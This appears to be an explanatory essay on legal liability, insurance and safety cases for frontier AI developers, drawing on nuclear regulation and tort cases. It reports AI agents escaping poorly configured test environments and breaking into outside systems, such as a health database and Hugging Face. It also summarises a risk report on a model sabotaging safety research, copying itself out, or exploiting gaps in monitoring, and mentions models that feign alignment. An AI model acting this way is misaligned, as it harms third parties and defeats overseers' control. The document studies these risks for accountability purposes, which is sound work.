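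Claimants under this statute must have lost money or property themselves, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case has some chance. Persuading a judge to halt an industry over a future catastrophe will be much harder. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports scepticism among lawyers about such claims in general. The companies had not responded in court by 13 November, and no ruling was known by early December.

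The incidents the nonprofits cite may help them more than the forecasts. Their complaint alleges that AI companies have been investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted without human intervention, and it describes some of them, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. An earlier break-in by a similar agent shows that a company should have expected an agent to break into a database, whereas an executive's fear that humanity might end does not.

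### Does quoting the warnings punish candour?

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) raises the worry that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". The companies that warn most honestly also produce the most evidence that they foresaw the harm, so their lawyers will press them to say less. If that happened, the public would lose information, and the more secretive companies would gain an advantage in court.

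VandeHei and Allen expect the companies' lawyers to reply that the laboratories warned people often and worked to limit the harm. This is a good answer if the work was adequate. The warnings alone don't help much, since a hospital that has never bought the product can't protect itself just because the chief executive described the danger in an interview.

Saying less can also be legally dangerous, because a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks. Before Anthropic's share offering, the website The State of AI argued that a prospectus that played down the danger would contradict the company's own head of alignment science. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic did warn in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety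 measures.

In Europe a developer gains little by keeping quiet about a hazard, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. If others publish, a developer that stayed silent is in the same position as one that spoke up. The court can also demand the developer's internal test results.

Liability for known hazards may discourage safety research, especially research that nobody else would do. If a laboratory can expose an unknown fault only by running an expensive experiment, the result may deprive it of the defence that nobody could have known about the fault, and its lawyers may prefer that it never run the experiment. American evidence law offers a partial model. A claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Legislators could give similar protection to general warnings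 and to safety findings that a company publishes promptly. They should not extend it to a company that finds a fault in its own product and keeps selling the product unchanged, since the company's records are then the best evidence of a bad decision.

### Knowing the hazard and knowing the defect

The dispute about candour becomes smaller once a court asks exactly what the developer knew.

| What the developer knew | What this helps to prove |
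|---|---|
| Advanced AI might one day kill everyone | That the activity is dangerous in general, but very little about any particular product |
| Agents sometimes break into outside systems when they cannot finish a task | That this kind of harm was foreseeable, so the developer should have tested for it and watched for it |
| This model guessed passwords in the developer's own tests | That the developer knew of the defect before the injury |

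Statements by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, show how far apart the first and last rows can be. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also says the risk from current models is low and his concern is a future superintelligence. A claimant injured by a current model could not fairly use the estimate without this qualification.

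European courts have disagreed about cases in the middle row. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the development-risk defence to a bottle of mineral water that had exploded because of a tiny crack. The manufacturer could not have found the crack in that bottle, but everyone in the industry knew that some bottles had such cracks. An English judge reached the same result in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), brought by more than a hundred people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, though for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV, which the tests of the time could not always detect.

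If the German and English approach prevails, a developer can't escape liability by saying that it had no way to find the one prompt that would set off a known kind of misconduct. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the known kinds probably include agents entering strangers' systems to finish a task. The blood comparison is limited, though, because the blood service knew which disease to expect, and "AI might go badly" is not a warning of any particular injury. The defence would therefore still be available for something like emergent misalignment before February 2025, when even specialists found the result highly surprising.

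### When running the activity is enough

Strict liability for dangerous activities would avoid most of these questions. The decision to run the activity would be enough to make the developer liable, as it was for the mill owners who filled their reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*, so a court would not ask what the developer could have discovered about a particular fault.

The best-known proposal is in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. Developers cannot yet ensure that these systems will behave as intended, so a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne similarly writes that companies must consider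 whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the harm that AI agents do to third parties.

In a negligence case, a court considers whether the company should have taken some precaution that it left out, but rarely whether it should have carried on the activity at all, or on such a large scale. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1980 that a careful company may do too much of something dangerous under this rule, because it pays for none of the accidents that happen despite its care. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so it has a reason to do less of the activity or to look for precautions that no judge has thought of.

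Developers' warnings would matter more under this rule than in an ordinary product claim, because an executive's forecast of disaster is poor evidence that a particular model is defective but fairly good evidence of the serious risk required for an activity to count as abnormally dangerous. The developer's best reply is that the activity must also be uncommon, and more than a billion people now use AI. Weil's supporters can answer that only a handful of companies train frontier models.

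Opponents of strict liability also worry about innovation. A developer that cures a disease with AI captures only part of the benefit, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage work that does more good than harm. The rule might also favour small firms with few assets, which have less to lose, over rich ones that take safety seriously. The first objection is a reason to reward useful research directly, for example with public money, but it is less clear why people injured by a model should subsidise it.

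Defenders of negligence also argue that companies can learn from negligence rulings what care requires. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), prefers negligence because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems and to how carefully they work. When a court rules that a company should have monitored its tests, other companies learn that they should monitor theirs, which they could not learn from an award of damages alone. Courts can also raise the standard as knowledge improves.

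This is persuasive for containment and monitoring, where investigators of the summer's break-ins could name cheap precautions that the developers had missed. It is less persuasive for training, because the case for strict liability is strongest where nobody yet knows what reasonable care would be. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the conduct of Mythos 5, and a jury would have even more trouble deciding which mix of training exercises a reasonable developer would have chosen.

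### A loss too large to pay

Neither rule works properly if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a planned model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in losses, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, even under strict liability.

Now suppose a safeguard that would remove the risk costs $200 million. It is well worth buying for society, but the developer would be spending $200 million to save $50 million. The threat of a lawsuit for the full $500 billion wouldn't change this, because the developer can't lose more than it has. Negligence law has the same limit. A court would probably find afterwards that leaving out the safeguard was careless, but the bankrupt company would still pay no more than $50 billion.

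Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, from near misses. If an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. American courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement for these cases.

In the example, the developer's calculation leaves out $450 million of the expected harm. If the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a near miss, the court would have to add $45 billion in punitive damages to the award for the near miss to make up the difference. The developer could just about pay that. But if the near miss did only $10 million of damage, the punitive damages would be 4,500 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation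 will satisfy the Constitution. The proposal would therefore need either a change in the case law or a different legal form, such as a fine or a tax.

The calculation also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $4.5 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. And the method fails completely for a catastrophe without an earlier near miss. Still, the method addresses the right problem, since a payment due only after an enormous disaster cannot influence a company that expects to be bankrupt by then.

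### Insurance

A government could also require developers to carry insurance, as it does with drivers. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would want to see test results and could charge more for a dangerous release, which is why Weil's proposal includes compulsory insurance. The requirement works only if insurers are willing to sell the coverage.

Many insurers have been moving the other way. Verisk, an American company that writes standard insurance wording, prepared clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI. One fear is that a single fault in a popular model could injure thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers can cover house fires because most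 houses don't burn down at the same time. Some specialists sell cover for AI, usually with limits far below the cost of a catastrophe.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Insurance did not fully cover even an ordinary legal dispute, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

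The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, regardless of who caused the accident. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. For a serious accident, operators also give up the defense that they were not at fault. They are not liable beyond the total, but Congress has promised to decide afterwards what else to do for the victims.

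No very large loss has ever tested the Act. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million in payments and legal expenses. A loss of $500 billion would exhaust the pool and leave about 97 per cent of the damage uncovered.

A pool of frontier developers could still improve on the present position. If five companies, each able to pay $50 billion, agreed to cover one another, the amount available in the example would rise from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the expected payment from $50 million to $250 million. But the company that made the risky decision would still lose only its own $50 billion, so the pool would have to inspect its members and charge the careless ones more. American nuclear operators set up such an inspection body after Three Mile Island. AI companies might resist showing their training methods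 to competitors, and an independent inspector would have to know what to look for.

A liability cap makes such a scheme easier to insure but leaves part of the loss with the victims or the taxpayer. Unlimited liability doesn't necessarily avoid this. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet after Fukushima the government had to advance the money for compensation, which TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are repaying over decades.

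## What does a safety case do with hazards from outside?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writer has to consider outside causes before they contribute to a loss and state what the organisation will do about them, whereas courts mostly consider such causes afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been trying to write them for frontier models.

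### From the top claim to the remaining risk

The author begins with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. At a nuclear power station, the top claim might be that the reactor will stay cool if the site loses its electricity supply. That depends on smaller claims: the backup generators will start, they have fuel for a week, and water cannot reach them. The evidence might include monthly test starts, fuel records and a survey of the ground.

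Evidence supports a claim only when an argument connects the two. A generator that starts on a mild morning may not start in an ice storm, so whoever writes the safety case has to explain why the tests resemble the conditions that matter. Feakins and colleagues criticise an early AI safety case template for leaving out this step and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

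The author also states the scope, for instance that the case covers normal operation but not major repairs. The author then lists assumptions, which the case relies on without proving. One might be that fuel tankers can reach the site within a week. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in which assumptions have their own symbol, so that a reader can see which claims the case does not support.

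Some risk always remains. British law requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so it may stop only when a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, also gives its inspectors numerical guidelines. Under its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, inspectors do not ask for improvements. Between these levels, the operator must show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable, and then accepts the remaining risk.

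### Floods and aircraft at a nuclear site

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the edition the draft is meant to replace, defines external hazards as natural or man-made hazards that originate outside the site and its processes. The operator may have "very little or no control over the initiating event". The examples include earthquakes, floods, extreme weather and aircraft crashes, and ONR also treats terrorist attacks as external.

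These are external dangers in the sense of this debate, since nobody at the power station decides that it will rain. ONR nevertheless makes the operator deal with them, in several steps:

1. The operator identifies every external hazard that could affect safety, including combinations such as a storm that arrives with a high tide.
2. It may drop a hazard from the analysis only if the hazard could have no significant effect or is extremely rare, with a frequency below once in ten million years.
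3. For each remaining natural hazard, it works out how severe an event to expect once in 10,000 years, and shows that the plant can withstand it.
4. It then examines worse events, to check that a slightly higher flood would not cause a far larger release of radiation.

A plant that runs for 40 years has about a 0.4 per cent chance of a flood worse than the one in the third step, which is why there is a fourth step. At Fukushima, the water rose above the level the operator had planned for.

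ONR's *External Hazards* (2023), a guide for inspectors, explains how protecting a site from external hazards differs from dealing with other hazards. Engineers normally try to eliminate a hazard first, but an operator cannot eliminate the sea. It has to limit the consequences by choosing higher ground, raising the equipment or keeping a second power supply elsewhere. An external hazard can also disable several protections at once, along with the roads that emergency crews would use. Classifying a hazard as external therefore affects which methods engineers use, but doesn't change who must use them. The draft principles add that the site licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety, although its contractors also have responsibilities.

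The owner of the ornamental lakes in *Nichols v Marsland* escaped liability because nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to calculate how large a flood to prepare for and justify in writing any hazard it leaves out. It also has to design for crimes by strangers, even though such a crime can break the chain of causation in court.

The obvious weakness in the comparison with AI is that engineers can use centuries of river records to plot how often a flood of each height occurs, while nobody has such a curve for agents that leave their test environment. But when a hazard has no reliable frequency, ONR lets the operator design for a "maximum credible event" instead. An AI developer could do the same by assuming that a very capable agent will try to get out, and building the environment to hold it.

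### The first safety cases for frontier AI

Two papers from 2024 introduced safety cases to frontier AI, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Marie Buhl and colleagues. Clymer's group wrote that a developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then sketched safety cases based on the first two arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their published safety policies.

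The scope of a safety case was already known to be hard to state. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, pointed out that engineers assess a system's risks against a description of the conditions in which it is supposed to work. A self-driving car might be limited to dry motorways by day, but a general-purpose model has no such limits, so the list of possible hazards is endless. Khlaaf also warned against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended, since the intended behaviour may itself harm someone.

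Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that the AI proposals use the name "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that most of the proposals start too late, at the decision to release a finished model, and rely largely on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions include what to filter from the training data and whether to use a design that hides the model's reasoning.

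Feakins and colleagues also question how developers choose the hazards. Clymer's group considered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions, and who decides. Such a threshold would exclude most of the harms in this debate, including the deaths of individual users, the break-ins of summer 2026 and the attack on a single hospital. A developer's safety case could omit these harms and still be honest and complete within its chosen scope.

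Their own example has the same problem. Its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. It does improve on the earlier sketches by supporting each claim with measures from development, release and the period afterwards.

### Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview

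Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview is built much like a safety case. In it, Anthropic assesses whether the model might, on its own initiative, misuse its access inside an organisation in a way that makes later disasters more likely. It asks separately whether the model would attempt this and whether an attempt would succeed. It then examines six routes to harm, such as the model sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

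The conclusion depends on these exclusions and assumptions:

| Matter | How Anthropic treats it | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes by the model | Excludes them | They are not part of the threat under study |
| Deliberate misuse by people | Excludes it | The same |
| Harm through customers' use | Excludes it | Only a limited group of customers has access |
| Theft of the model by states or well-placed insiders | Leaves it outside the security standard | Defence would need more investment than it has yet made |
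| Routes to harm beyond the six | Assumes that the six represent them well enough | Similar precautions would work against similar routes |
| Known gaps in monitoring | Assumes that the model would not reliably exploit them | It did not name them when asked to guess the main weaknesses |
| Faults in test environments | Admits that they may occur | It expects the model would be fairly likely to fail to break out |

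Most of these choices are reasonable individually. A document about a model's own misconduct need not cover criminals if another document does. But readers can mistake "very low" for a statement about the model as a whole, when it covers only one kind of harm.

Anthropic also rates the strength of each reason for thinking a route unlikely to lead to harm. Every rating is "moderate" or "weak", and none is "strong". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but some of these overlap. For example, Anthropic's belief that the model has no harmful aims rests partly on monitoring, and Anthropic would also rely on monitoring to catch the model if that belief were wrong.

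### "The model has no internet access"

Suppose a developer plans to run hacking tests in an environment that a contractor has built. The top claim of its safety case is that the tests will harm nobody outside the laboratory. Two smaller claims support it: the agents can attack only the practice targets, and staff will notice and stop anything unusual. The first depends on the statement that the model has no internet access. The same statement turned out to be false in Anthropic's tests in 2026.

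The author can record the statement as an assumption or as a claim that needs evidence.

| | As an assumption | As a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The contractor's environment has no internet access | An agent inside the environment cannot reach any outside address |
| Support | The contractor's word | A named engineer tried every route an agent could use, on the day of the test |
| After a change to the network | Probably nothing happens | The engineer repeats the checks before the next run |
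| If it is false | The developer relied on something that nobody had checked | The engineer missed a route, or somebody skipped the check |

The choice also affects the estimate of the risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has left a connection open. If so, there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent attacks a real system, and a 10 per cent chance that the staff monitoring the test notice too late. Multiplying these gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm. An author who assumes that the connection is closed will put the chance at zero, and may drop the monitoring as an unnecessary expense. Without monitoring, the chance of harm rises to 1 in 100, while the document still lists it as zero. The chance is also 1 in 100 if the fault that opens the connection disables the monitoring too.

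Weak evidence can also mislead. If an engineer tries to open one web page and fails, that shows only that one route is closed. An agent might still get out through the service that supplies software updates.

If the statement is false and an agent breaks into a hospital, the developer should answer to the hospital however it recorded the statement, because it chose to run the test and the hospital never agreed to rely on the contractor. The developer may be able to sue the contractor for breaking their agreement, and the hospital may be able to sue the contractor too. The wording does affect how easily an investigator can find the failure. If the statement was recorded as a claim, the investigator has an engineer to question and a dated check to examine, but if it was recorded as an assumption, each company can say it thought the other had looked.

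A safety case still needs assumptions, because nobody can prove everything. An assumption is acceptable when checking it would take a lot of time or money, or when its failure would do little damage. Here, an engineer could try the connections in perhaps an afternoon, and a failure would do more than a little damage.

### Writing the decision down

Before anyone writes a safety case, an open connection may be a danger that nobody has considered. Once the author writes "we assume that there is no connection", somebody has decided to rely on that assumption. Luhmann counted an omission as a decision only if it was clear what the person should have done, and a good safety case makes that clear.

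Anthropic wrote in its April report that its test environments "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that could let a model as competent as Mythos Preview escape, and that its main system for monitoring agents did not cover most evaluations. Three months later, it disclosed that other Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during evaluations that nobody was watching closely enough. One of these incidents had happened in January, but Anthropic did not know about it in April.

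Anthropic could therefore hardly have claimed that nobody had thought of the hazard of a leaky test environment. But the April report is mostly about danger to Anthropic's own systems and research, and through them to the world later on. The six routes did not include a break-in at an unrelated company during a test. Anthropic recorded the hazard but did not close the gap in time, perhaps because the people it might harm were outside the report's scope.

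A written decision can also be used as evidence in court. A plaintiff can usually obtain a company's internal documents, and a safety case is more useful to the plaintiff than an executive's general warning about AI because it names a hazard, a precaution and the person who judged the precaution sufficient. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) shows the danger for the company. A boy was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after being hit from behind. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because there was evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had put off cheap repairs to save money.

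A safety case can also help the developer that wrote it. If the developer identified a hazard, compared several precautions and chose a sensible one, the document is good evidence that it took care, even if the precaution failed. A court may still find that the safety case was itself careless. Lawyers may therefore press engineers to write vaguely, just as they may press executives to say less.

The hardest question is who may accept the remaining risk. Safety engineers call whoever does so the "risk owner". Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training makes the model less likely to help with weapons but more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to "own" the flattery. That word is misleading because the developer makes the decision, while most of the harm falls on the users who get bad advice.

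Nuclear operators also accept risks on behalf of their neighbours, but a public regulator publishes limits and can shut the plant down. Anthropic gives no figure for "very low" and decided for itself that the risk was acceptable. A figure would have been little more than a guess, and a false one might be worse than none. The difficulty of estimating the risk is a reason for somebody other than the developer, which gains from the release, to judge whether the uncertainty is acceptable.

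### Does it improve accountability or only document it?

The best argument for safety cases is that outsiders can check reasoning only when someone has written it down. For example, Anthropic's report explains why the company believes that Mythos Preview, if it misbehaved at all, would probably do so several times, giving the monitors more than one chance to catch it. Anthropic imagines a model that decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, with whatever probability makes exactly one attack most likely. Even that model, Anthropic calculates, would attack either never or more than once about 63 per cent of the time.

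That figure is right, but it does not establish the point. At that rate, the model never attacks in about 37 per cent of cases, attacks once in another 37 per cent, and attacks more than once in 26 per cent. So when it attacks at all, it stops at one attack about 58 per cent of the time. The conclusion may still be correct, because a model that attacked more readily would behave as Anthropic expects. But if Anthropic had published only the words "very low", nobody outside the company could have noticed this weakness in the argument.

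A safety case can also give a named person a continuing duty. ONR expects the people directly responsible for safety to own the case and update it after modifications, accidents elsewhere and new research. An AI developer working to that standard would have had to review its safety case for internet access again each time it tested a more capable model.

Critics of safety cases argue that people can write them to justify decisions they have already made. Engineers call this "paper safety". In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

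ONR warns against "back-fitting an argument" to design or business decisions a company has already made, and wants operators to show that they control a hazard before the risk exists. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published its report. Anthropic had reviewed the model for a day before this use began, but it concedes that it did not then know how much risk the model posed. By ONR's standard, the full argument came too late for the decision on internal use, but in time for any wider release.

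Even the nuclear industry has not solved the problem. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) quotes a senior official who wants safety cases restored to "their original purpose – a practical tool". The regulator's new safety assessment principles are part of that effort. It took comments on them until 18 September and planned to publish the final version in December, according to its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026).

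Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers would do better to collect evidence. Someone who has to argue that a product is safe tends to look for reasons to think so. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is for collecting evidence about hazards throughout development. Both can be right, since Greenblatt is describing the safety cases companies are tempted to write rather than the ones Feakins and colleagues say they ought to write.

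On balance, a safety case improves accountability when its author finishes it before the decision and someone with the power to refuse reads it. Otherwise it mostly helps investigators afterwards. That still matters, because without a safety case the developer could more easily claim that nobody had made a decision.

### What the new laws require

None of the main American state laws requires a safety case of the nuclear kind. They require the largest developers to report serious incidents and to publish a framework that describes in general terms how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

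| Rules | Start | What the developer writes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A public framework, and a report with each new frontier model | None before release; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public framework | None before release; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two states | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
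| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act from August 2026 | A framework, and a report on each model that justifies accepting its risks | The report goes to the Commission's AI Office; usually also outside evaluators |

California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to be honest. They must follow the frameworks they publish, explain any important change within 30 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital would normally fall below that. The law does cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which a framework limited to public releases would miss.

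Illinois requires audits, which the other two states do not. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to require them. Their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would pass a company whose framework was bad or left out the relevant hazard.

A company that signs the EU code has to define in advance which risks it would accept, explain why those limits are appropriate, and hold back a model that exceeds them. It must also report why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If a conclusion depends on a closed internet connection, this would be a natural place to say so. The company still sets its own limits, but the AI Office can question them.

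The rules on incidents differ in a similar way. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but its definition includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. The EU code asks for a first report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt.

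## Is competition between laboratories a force or a choice?

A developer can follow every reporting rule and still argue that holding back a dangerous model would be pointless, because a rival would soon build one like it. This inevitability argument has three steps:

1. The dangerous ability will soon exist whatever any one developer does.
2. A developer that stops alone therefore changes very little.
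3. The hazard is therefore external to that developer, much as the weather is.

### Would the ability exist anyway?

The argument's first step, that the capability would have arrived anyway, is plausible for hacking because several companies' models were improving at once. But Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so without that model the capability could have arrived months later.

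A hospital can install many software fixes in seven months. OpenAI cites its president, Greg Brockman, on a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful attacking abilities become widespread. A company that believes in this window can't also say that timing makes no difference. A model built early and given to careful users may help defenders, as Anthropic intended when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But this benefit justifies how Anthropic handled the model, and would justify it equally if Anthropic had no rivals.

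The first step also assumes that rivals' speed is fixed. Rivals hurry partly because the leaders keep releasing better models, so a leader that cites the race is also helping to cause it.

### What one developer can change

The effect of one company stopping alone depends on the kind of harm. Criminals planning a break-in need only one capable model. If five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards and one company withdraws its model, the criminals will use another.

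Accidents in the laboratories are different because each developer adds its own risk to the total. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance per year that an agent escapes from a test and does serious damage. The chance of at least one such accident is then about 9.6 per cent a year. If one developer stops its tests, the chance falls to about 7.8 per cent, even if the other four continue theirs. The break-ins of summer 2026 were harms of this kind, since no rival would have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI's agents had not.

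A developer can also take many precautions without stopping development. Rivalry may explain why staff were in a hurry, but checking that a test environment is closed takes perhaps an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, goes further than the second step and argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic reasons that if others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

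The argument that a careful company should keep competing could be right, but only if its rivals would carry on without it, if their safeguards are worse, and if the careful company's influence outweighs the danger it adds by competing. The last is a judgment the company makes about itself. Every company has a reason to think it is the careful one, and they can't all be more careful than the rest.

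### Whose choice is the race?

OpenAI and Anthropic each face an external danger in the other's next model. But the race is not like the weather for the competing companies as a group, because it would end if they all stopped.

No single person or organisation makes decisions for all five rival companies. A chief executive can halt training only at their own company, and competition law may forbid rivals to agree to limit what they sell unless a government permits it.

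| Who decides | What they can change | What stays outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own tests, safeguards and release dates | Its rivals' models |
| The leading developers together | How fast the most capable models improve | Developers that do not join |
| One government | What every developer in its territory may do | Developers abroad |
| Several governments | What developers in all their countries may do | Countries that stay out, and developers that cheat |

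A government can have the power to control a hazard that a company cannot. A company that sincerely makes the inevitability argument should want someone with more power to act, and opposing all rules meant to control the hazard would be hard to reconcile with that argument.

### Why courts give the argument little weight

If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, American courts generally hold both liable. Otherwise each could blame the other and the owner would get nothing.

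A developer sued over a criminal attack is in a slightly better position, since it can argue that the criminals already had an equally good tool. To make that argument, the developer has to point to a real tool that was available at the time. A prediction that a rival would have released one if the defendant had not is much weaker evidence.

A company cannot excuse poor precautions by showing that its competitors took none. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up a storm warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

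The argument deserves more attention when someone is comparing policies. If a government stops one company and its rivals take over four fifths of the work, the government gets only a fifth of the reduction it wanted, and may do better with a rule that covers all the companies.

Courts have dealt with this reasoning in disputes about coal. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), an American appeals court faulted a federal agency for assuming that new coal leases would not affect total emissions because other mines would supply the same amount. The agency could consider what other mines would do, but it needed evidence. An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) and refused permission for a mine, reasoning in part that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable just because someone else might cause it.

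### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written the behaviour of rivals into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", once it had rigorously confirmed the facts and if it met three conditions:

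- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to show this

When OpenAI announced the framework, it put the clause more bluntly: "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

The conditions do limit OpenAI, but the first is weaker than it looks. Once a careless rival has released its model, the overall risk is already higher, and OpenAI's further contribution will seem small beside it. The third ties OpenAI's minimum to the worst company in the market, so the minimum is very low if that company has almost no safeguards. The clause also covers "Critical" capabilities, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI must otherwise "halt further development" until it has specified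 adequate safeguards.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises less. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

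In Version 3, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen."
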